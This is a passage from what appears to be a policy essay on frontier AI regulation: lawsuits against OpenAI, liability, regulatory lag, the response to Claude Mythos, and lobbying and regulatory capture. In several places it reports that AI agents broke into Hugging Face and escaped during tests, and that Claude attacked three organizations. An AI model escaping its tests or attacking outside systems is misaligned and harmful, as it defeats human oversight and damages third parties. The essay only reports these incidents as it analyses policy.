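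Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. They mainly allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it knew of serious dangers. The complaints also cite the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it launched in August.

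Texas followed with a suit against OpenAI on October 23. Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, was in a close Senate race at the time. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's campaign. The allegations may still be true, but elected prosecutors choose whom to sue.

The potential penalties are much larger than those in the state frontier laws. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer law, and the state says in its complaint that ChatGPT has millions of users there. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion. Courts rarely award close to the maximum, but companies do settle. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims from nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media, according to Fortune's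 *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

Some states want court orders as well as money. Texas is asking for one that would require a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models. Some of the other states suing want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a judge agreed, OpenAI would need permission to release a model, but its competitors wouldn't. I doubt that consumer law is a good basis for this, because a judge would be designing an approval system around one state's complaint.

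The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, is investigating too. It confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC sent demands to people at other AI companies as well, but didn't name them.

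The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind, so it often negotiates a 20-year order and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. This could make safety promises easier to enforce, including those in the policies that companies keep separate from their legally required frameworks. But a company can also avoid deceiving people by promising less. A developer that openly warned that its model might help someone make a weapon would be harder to accuse of deception, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

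### Which harms suit a lawsuit

Lawsuits work best when a harm happens often, when victims can trace it to one company, and when money can make up for much of it. Leaked personal data, bad financial advice and an agent that deletes a customer's files all meet these conditions. Courts see enough of these cases to learn what reasonable care looks like, and companies can estimate what they will owe.

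An engineered pandemic meets none of these criteria. It might happen only once, and investigators might never learn whether the culprit had relied on one company's model, several models or a textbook. Liability also can't do much about competitive pressure among developers. Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that if one developer's release pushes its rivals to cut corners, courts couldn't sensibly make that developer pay for the rivals' accidents.

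Ramakrishnan, Anderljung and Matthew van der Merwe see liability mainly as a "gap-filler" until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, because liability directly addresses the basic problem that developers impose risks on other people. Weil is right about the problem, but the gap-filler view looks stronger on catastrophic risk. Weil also accepts that liability can deter large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones.

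Liability can also be too strong. Suppose a free chatbot answers medical questions, and the average answer is worth $5 to users, does $1 of harm, and earns the company one cent. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would stop answering medical questions, and users would lose $4 of net benefit each time. Charging for answers would help, but many of the people who benefit most couldn't pay.

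In the 1980s, lawsuits led two of the three American makers of a combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine to leave the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. In 1986, Congress limited lawsuits against manufacturers and set up a compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that plaintiffs' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". That doesn't look close to happening, since OpenAI is worth over a trillion dollars while facing dozens of suits. Small developers and those that give their models away are more vulnerable, because they may have no revenue to pay for defending even a weak case.

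### Bills to widen or narrow liability

Apart from the duty of care in the stalled Senate draft, one federal bill would make AI developers easier to sue and another would make them harder to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems to be products and let victims, state attorneys general and the Justice Department sue over defective ones in federal court. That would settle whether AI systems are products, which OpenAI and Google are fighting over. The RISE Act, from Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish technical details about the model. The reasoning is that a doctor who knows the model's limits can better catch its mistakes. Congress has passed neither bill, and both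 will expire when the new Congress begins in January.

Since January 2026, California has barred any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rule should matter most for agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for the largest harms, such as mass deaths, if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Legislators instead passed SB 315, which requires yearly audits. Like the Price-Anderson Act, SB 3444 would have limited what a company could owe after a disaster, but it left out the compulsory insurance and the shared fund, so the victims of a developer that was careless but not reckless could have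 received no compensation.

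## How far does the law lag behind the technology, and does it matter?

Lawsuits come after an injury, and statutes and agency rules often come years after the technology they deal with. This delay between technology and rules is called regulatory lag, or the pacing problem. AI looks like an extreme case, since the leading developers release new models every few months and Congress has debated frontier AI for more than two years without passing a law.

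*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, explains why some delay is hard to avoid. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many businesses and habits depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Leaded gasoline is a good example of the second half of this problem, which is called Collingridge's dilemma. American companies started selling it in 1923, and public health experts were warning about it within two years, but the government didn't finish banning it for cars on the road until 1996.

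Collingridge was writing about knowledge, but people who complain that the law can't keep up with AI often mean that procedure is slow or that politicians have chosen not to act. These problems need different remedies. Congress can give agencies a faster way to write rules, but that won't help if Congress never passes a law for them to carry out.

### How long federal rules take

After Congress passes a statute, an agency usually has to fill in the details. It drafts a rule, estimates the costs and benefits, publishes the proposal for public comment, and answers the important comments before it issues a final version. The White House reviews the most significant rules.

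The Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied 16 rules in detail for *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). The rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO warned that its sample wasn't representative, and the agencies could provide little data of their own.

The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports much shorter times, with a median of 401 days and 46% of rules finished within a year. But Cato measured from the date the agency published a proposal, while GAO measured from when the agency began work, so much of the difference may be drafting time. Times also vary by agency. The Environmental Protection Agency's air office typically needs two and a half years for a significant rule, while the agency that runs Medicare needs just over one.

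Rules for frontier AI would probably take longer than most, because they would be expensive and the evidence is disputed. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors stronger regulation, found that economically significant rules took 41% longer than average. Those with an extra round of early comments took 4.4 years.

White House review may get too much of the blame for slow rulemaking. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) found that formal review took only about 6% of the total time for economically significant rules, or less than three months of a four-year process. That figure excludes any informal delay.

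Agencies can move much faster in an emergency. If they have "good cause", they can issue a rule first and take comments afterward. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that agencies issued 128 of the 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025 without first publishing a proposal and waiting for comments. Covid-19 accounted for 55 of them. Congress can also waive the usual steps, as it did in March 2020 for the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to businesses during the pandemic. The program opened a week after the president signed the law. But the rush made fraud easier, and the lending agency's inspector general later estimated that about $64 billion of the loans were potentially fraudulent.

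The government has already lost one AI rule because its procedure was slow. Biden ordered his reporting requirement in October 2023, but the Commerce Department didn't propose a permanent version until September 2024 and hadn't finished it when Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The Trump administration could have repealed a finished rule too, but it would normally have had to go through notice and comment first.

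### From SB 1047 to the first compulsory audits

The states' record is easier to date.

| Date | Step | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | California state senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 | 0 |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes it | 8 |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | 20 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | 23 |
| July 2026 | Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315 | 29 |
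| January 2027 | The New York and Illinois laws take effect | 35 |
| January 2028 | Illinois's audit requirement begins | 47 |

The first compulsory audit will come almost four years after the first bill, but slow procedure accounts for very little of that time. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in under seven months, and the bill would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026. Newsom vetoed it, and the legislature then chose to leave audits out of SB 53, so compulsory audits will instead start two years later, in another state.

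The longest single delay is the eighteen months between Pritzker's signature and the start of the audit requirement. Illinois legislators chose that delay, presumably to give companies time to prepare and auditors time to hire. Legislators wrote the main duties in SB 53 into the statute itself, so those duties applied without an agency having to write rules first.

### The European Union's five years

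The European Union started three years before California and had to change its plan halfway through.

| Date | Step | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament votes to add duties for foundation models | 26 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on rules for general-purpose models | 32 |
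| August 2024 | The act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them | 63 |
| October 2026 | The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | 66 |

The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and contained almost nothing about models with many uses. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators took about a year to agree on rules for these models, partly because France, Germany and Italy resisted binding ones. Legislators also wrote a further two-year delay into the act so that companies could prepare and the Commission could set up an AI Office.

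Since then the Commission has moved fairly quickly. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organizations, the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

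The act took five years of work and may still not cover the escapes. It exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the act's reach. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the EU's law will carry strong penalties but won't apply to one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

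### Counting doublings

The FRONTIER Act would be much faster on paper. The July text from the U.S. House gives the under secretary 180 days to write rules for licensing IVOs and minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks and hire a compliance auditor. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the rules and requirements would be due by August 28, 2027, and the frameworks by March 1, 2028.

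One way to judge those deadlines is by how much models would improve in the meantime. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much faster. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023.

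That estimate may be too slow for the latest models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's November assessment put the recent speed-up at Anthropic at about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The assessment used a broader index of capabilities, so applying the same speed-up to task length is a guess. The table still shows both rates.

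| Period in the FRONTIER Act | Doublings at 131 days each | Growth in task length | Doublings if progress is twice as fast | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days, for the rules | 1.4 | 2.6-fold | 2.7 | 6.7-fold |
| One year, for frameworks and audits | 2.8 | 6.9-fold | 5.6 | 48-fold |
| Two years, the longest allowed gap between threshold reviews | 5.6 | 48-fold | 11.1 | About 2,300-fold |

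So if the best model could do half of all 16-hour tasks on the day the president signed the bill, a year later the best model could do half of all 110-hour tasks, each nearly three weeks' work for a person. At the faster rate, each task would be more than four months' work.

The trend looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's tasks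 are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than most real work.

A more basic problem with counting doublings is that many rules don't go out of date when models improve. Whistleblower protections and a duty to report a stolen model within 72 hours make as much sense for a model with a three-week horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon. Compute thresholds and lists of required tests do go out of date. King praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving today's technical standards out of the statute, since they would become miscalibrated or stop applying. King adds that the model might one day be the wrong thing to regulate, if the risk comes more from how customers adapt it.

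The under secretary would probably have trouble meeting the 180-day deadline, which is about half the time that the fastest of GAO's 16 rules took. The bill requires the ordinary procedure, which includes the good-cause exception. Agencies sometimes invoke that exception by arguing that a statutory deadline leaves no time for comments, but judges have often refused to accept a deadline alone as good cause. If the under secretary missed the deadline, the main remedy would be a lawsuit by someone affected by the delay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018). Congress could also hold hearings or threaten the agency's budget. The companies' one-year deadline would keep running, because it starts when the bill is enacted, not when the rules are issued.

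### The response to Claude Mythos

The government was also slow in the spring of 2026, even though it could have prepared without a new rule. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. IFP points out that there had been more than a year of warnings that models were approaching this level. One came from Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign.

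When Mythos arrived, nine months after the AI Action Plan, CAISI already had its testing agreements and the tasks the plan had given it. The plan also called for a center where banks, utilities and similar companies could report AI-enabled attacks and warn one another. Judging by IFP's account, that center still wasn't running.

Officials improvised most of the rest. Within days, the White House had formed a task force of several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had called bank chief executives to a hurried meeting. Only some agencies got access to Mythos. Even CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, still had none weeks later. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 about two months after the announcement, and officials took another two months to finish the review process it called for.

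IFP wants a bigger budget for CAISI, so it has a reason to call the government "largely unprepared", but CISA's lack of access is hard to defend. An agency doesn't need a regulation to try out software, so slow rulemaking can't explain it. Politics may explain some of it, because in February Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, which may have discouraged officials from asking for the newest one.

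The government had time to respond mostly because Anthropic decided not to sell the model to everyone. If a developer had published the weights of a similar model, hackers would have had it on the same day as the task force. By June, officials had found that they could use export controls to take a model offline quickly, but they had published no criteria for when to do so.

### Should legislators wait?

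Legislators who act early may regulate the wrong thing. The EU's 2021 proposal is the clearest case. Compute thresholds have also become a worse guide to capability since 2023. Fears about a particular model can look odd later. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it worried about misuse. By 2024, a hobbyist could train an equivalent for less than $1,000. If Congress had written a licensing law around GPT-2, that law might now cover thousands of harmless projects.

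Waiting can also improve the law. Companies only began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, so the legislators who wrote SB 53 had two years of examples to work from that didn't exist in 2021. A rule that delays useful models also does some harm every month it applies.

But some mistakes can't be undone. Nobody can recall published weights or reverse an engineered pandemic. Models also get harder to regulate with time, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Each year, more hospitals, banks and government offices organize their work around them, and developers have more money to spend on lobbying.

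Waiting also won't necessarily produce better evidence. Collingridge assumed that people learn what a technology does as they use it, but much of what matters about frontier AI happens inside a few companies, and even METR had to leave most of its best evidence about Anthropic unpublished. It is also getting harder to measure what models can do with public tests, according to METR's latest survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Congress would learn more by requiring incident reports now than by waiting, and the requirement would do little harm if it proved unnecessary.

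A rough calculation can help decide when to delay more expensive rules. Suppose a law would cost companies $1 billion a year and has a 50% chance of targeting the right danger, in which case it would prevent an accident that otherwise has a 1% chance of happening each year. Everyone will know in a year whether the target was right. Passing the law now instead of waiting costs $1 billion and has a 50% chance of removing that year's 1% risk, so it's worth doing if the accident would cost more than $200 billion.

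That assumes Congress would repeal a mistaken law after a year. If a mistaken law lasted ten years, there would be an even chance of wasting another $9 billion. The expected cost of acting now would rise to $5.5 billion, and the accident would have to cost more than $1.1 trillion to justify it. The cost of an engineered pandemic as bad as Covid-19 would exceed both thresholds. For smaller disasters, whether to act now depends on how easily legislators can fix their mistakes. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

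### Ways to narrow the gap

The simplest way to make a law easier to correct is to let an agency adjust parts of it. The European Commission can already adjust its compute threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary adjust thresholds in one direction only. The under secretary would have to review them at least every two years, and a change couldn't take effect until at least 180 days after publication. A review every six months would limit the technology's advance between reviews to one or two doublings at METR's January rate.

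A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. In the example above, it would bring the break-even point back toward $200 billion, because a mistaken law would end by itself. But a good law would also end if Congress were deadlocked. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about hacking threats, expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress took six weeks to restore it even though it had support in both parties. For frontier AI, a compulsory review every two years seems safer than automatic expiry. If Congress preempts the states, though, a sunset clause on the preemption would make sense, because the state rules would come back if the federal ones worked poorly.

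Legislators can also tie duties to a model's abilities, as companies do in their safety frameworks. If Congress had passed a law in 2024 requiring extra security for any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, the duty would have applied to Mythos the day someone measured that ability, with no need for an executive order two months later.

But someone has to do the measuring, and tests can go out of date faster than statutes. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. A law that imposed duties at a 40-hour horizon would have relied on a number METR couldn't measure reliably. METR also needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and doesn't evaluate all of them. So Congress should describe the dangerous ability in the statute, let an agency choose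 and replace the tests, and require developers to take the precautions if the tests can't show whether a model has that ability.

That takes skilled staff, and the government has to hire them before the emergency. This may be the most useful reform because it doesn't depend on predicting the right rule. Some of it can also start without Congress. IFP suggests that the Commerce Department could draw on a fund for one-time expenses, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could pay CAISI to run tests for them, or lend it staff. IFP calls such loans and purchases stopgaps, but a few borrowed specialists and a rehearsed plan for sharing access to a dangerous model would have helped in April.

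### What lag doesn't explain

Slow procedure explains very little of why the United States has no federal frontier AI law. No agency is late with its rules for frontier developers, because Congress hasn't told any agency to write them. Congress can also act quickly on technology when it wants to. In 2024, a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban went from introduction to signature in 50 days. Trump then put off enforcing it for a year, for reasons that also had nothing to do with procedure.

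The frontier bills ran into disagreements. House Democrats rejected the Great American AI Act draft over preemption, senators disagreed about which risks to cover, and Trump opposes regulation. A minority can also block most bills in the Senate because they need 60 votes, so even the new Democratic majority, with at least 54 seats, could need six Republicans. But senators choose whether to block a bill, and a faster way of writing rules wouldn't change their votes.

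Lag explains more about the laws that did pass. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels wrote their rules before AI agents broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026, and the rules have gaps as a result. Lag also explains part of the confusion over Mythos, though officials had enough warning to do better.

Procedure would matter much more if Congress passed a bill in 2027. Under the FRONTIER Act, Trump's commerce secretary would appoint the official who writes the rules. If that official took four years, the average GAO found, instead of 180 days, a law passed in March 2027 would get its first rules in 2031.

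## Have AI companies captured their regulators?

If slow procedure didn't stop Congress from regulating frontier AI, the AI companies may have. They employ hundreds of lobbyists, and their executives and investors put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections.

Two groups of critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, for opposite reasons. Campaign finance and consumer groups say the companies have weakened or blocked rules that would protect the public. Some investors and officials say the companies most worried about safety, above all Anthropic, want strict rules so that smaller rivals can't keep up.

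### What counts as capture

In the classic account of regulatory capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline into the American market since Congress created the board in 1938.

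Industries tend to win these fights because each company has more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule that keeps out competitors costs 100 million customers $10 a year each and brings five companies $200 million each. Any of the five would pay lobbyists to defend the rule, while a customer who spent an afternoon reading about it would lose more than $10 worth of time.

Officials can also drift toward an industry's view because they depend on it for information. For example, officials deciding how long a government review of a new model should take may ask the developer, which knows best how long its own tests took. The developer's answer may be honest and still suit the company. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources.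 *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the process of capture "need not be a corrupt one". It also warns that other groups would try to influence a central AI regulator, including doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies that might want protection from AI.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought people made the accusation too easily. Under the standard in their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), an accuser has to show three things:

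- what the public interest required, in enough detail for others to dispute it
- that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted
- that the industry intended this and took action to bring it about

A company can get a policy it likes without having captured its regulator. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should.

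The federal government barely has a frontier AI regulator to capture, since CAISI can't order a company to do anything. The accusation of capture is therefore mostly about legislators and the White House.

### Seventeen interviews

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked AI policy experts how companies influence American policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with academics, people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and current or former congressional staff. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most at the time.

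| Channel | What it means | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research, or supplying the computing it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing what to disclose about models | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
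| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favors | 4 |

Several experts worried that companies were setting the agenda by publishing their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's. Legislators in three states have since built laws around such policies. Wei and colleagues point out that this kind of influence isn't always harmful, and the legislators did need a model to work from. A current or former congressional staffer described a subtler problem. Companies like to argue about technical details, and a legislator who joins in is like someone disputing the military's statistics with the military.

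Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy, though many worried about the companies' influence. Most of the experts feared weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

The counts show which channels experts noticed, not how much each channel changed policy. The researchers also found some of the experts through their own contacts. The interviews took place before all three state laws and nearly all the election spending, so donations would probably rank higher today.

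### Lobbyists

Federal lobbying disclosures give firmer numbers. The table shows lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, as compiled by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The second-quarter figures come from its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and the first-quarter figures appear in Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*.

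| | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $3.0 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent almost as much on lobbying in six months as CAISI has to spend in the whole year. The six companies paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, about three for every five members of Congress.

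The AI developers' spending is growing fast. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from a watchdog group, puts the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 61% in a year. (POGO's totals run higher than Issue One's, so they don't belong in the same table.)

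Much of the larger companies' lobbying has nothing to do with frontier models. For example, Issue One says that Meta tried to add legal immunity for itself to a bill on children's online safety. The sums are also tiny for the companies. Anthropic's lobbying spending in its record quarter was about 0.02% of what it spent on computing and infrastructure in the next quarter. If a few million dollars reliably bought policy, developers would presumably spend far more.

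### Two campaigns with opposite aims

In the 2026 midterms, AI money went to both sides of the debate over regulation through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei personally gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on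 condition that the money not go to elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's combined total is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

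The general election went badly for the donors. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. In the competitive race where it spent the most, two of its committees put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. The side backed by AI and cryptocurrency committees lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning (White 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Those figures combine the two industries, so they don't measure how AI money did by itself. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

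Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes the strongest case that the money matters anyway. It counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leaders to industry-affiliated committees and nonprofits, and argues that such spending affects who can run for office and how the winners vote. A super PAC's spending against one politician can also influence others. State legislators considering an AI bill now know that a national network might spend $8 million to defeat them. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) says one aim of the spending is to punish lawmakers who push for state rules.

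But the donors disagree about regulation. In the Bores race, the side that wanted more regulation spent almost twice as much as the other side, but lost. That spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

The Brockmans gave $25 million to Trump's political committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Some other election spending is harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing Sledge's analysis, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

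### Moving between companies and government

People move between government and AI companies in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Michael Kratsios, one of the two White House officials now overseeing CAISI, used to be an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers. Wei and colleagues cite an aide to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI.

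Some executives advise the government without leaving their companies. Issue One reports that Trump appointed Marc Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Oracle's Larry Ellison to a White House council on AI.

These moves are stronger evidence of access than of capture. The government needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them have worked for a developer. An official who hopes to return to a developer has a reason to be lenient with it, but may also be the only official involved who can tell when it is bluffing.

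### Applying the test to five decisions

#### The audit that New York dropped

New York's RAISE Act ended up without the outside audits its supporters had wanted. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audit provision was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

The first two parts of the Carpenter and Moss test look fairly easy to meet. Outside audits would help the public check whether developers keep their promises, and New York's law is weaker without them. Industry intent is also fairly clear. In November 2025, while Hochul was deciding what to do with the bill, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target.

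It is harder to show that industry pressure caused this change. Hochul had her own reasons to stay close to California's law, which doesn't require audits. She had objected to vague obligations, and Trump had just ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. It is also unclear when the audit requirement was dropped. NYU Stern says that New York had "initially passed" it, while MultiState's account of the final deal mentions audits only in earlier drafts. If legislators dropped the requirement before voting in June 2025, Hochul's later negotiations can't be the reason. A company's markup of the bill with the audit section crossed out would settle the question, but without one, this is a plausible case of weak capture.

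#### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before release. The White House called off a planned signing, and the order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, said the voluntary review fosters a "Wild West environment", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*.

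Developers had an obvious reason to want the change. If a new model would bring in an extra $30 million a day, releasing it 60 days earlier is worth $1.8 billion. But a motive and convenient timing don't show who changed the president's mind. Anyone alleging capture would have to show that companies asked for the cut and that officials made it for that reason.

Several officials didn't need companies to persuade them. Transformer describes a White House divided into factions, with one deputy economic adviser pushing for a more industry-friendly line. An official who sincerely believes that long reviews help China may give companies what they want without being captured by them. Officials may also have accepted a shorter review period to get companies to take part, since the review is voluntary. It isn't obvious that the public lost much, since officials finished their extra tests of GPT-5.6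 in less than two weeks.

#### The framework only some companies have seen

The White House previewed its unpublished framework for that order only to selected technology companies. According to Stan, the coalition that wants it released argues that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, because everyone else has to guess at rules those developers already know.

This looks most like the favoritism in Stigler's theory. A company that has read the rules can design its tests to fit them, and one invited to comment may get them changed. Ordinary rulemaking would have required the administration to publish a proposal and let anyone respond.

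There is no evidence that the large companies asked for secrecy. Officials may have shown them the framework simply because they were the developers most likely to have a covered model soon. The public interest has suffered and large companies have gained, but carelessness or a general preference for secrecy would explain this as well as capture does.

#### The drive for preemption

Intent and action are easiest to prove in the campaign to override state laws. Leading the Future openly advocates a single set of national rules and has spent millions of dollars pursuing it.

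The campaign has mostly failed. The Senate removed the proposed ten-year moratorium in 2025, and Transformer reports that the preemption clause in the Great American AI Act draft "all but killed its chances" in this Congress. Trump's order against state laws hasn't undone any of the three frontier statutes. Under the Carpenter and Moss standard, an attempt counts as capture only if it changes policy.

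Preemption can be in the public interest if a good federal law replaces the state ones. The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws is better evidence of bad intent than support for preemption in general, because it included no federal rules to replace them. A company that asks for preemption together with strong federal rules has a more respectable argument, even if the company would also save money.

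#### Two developers against the trade groups

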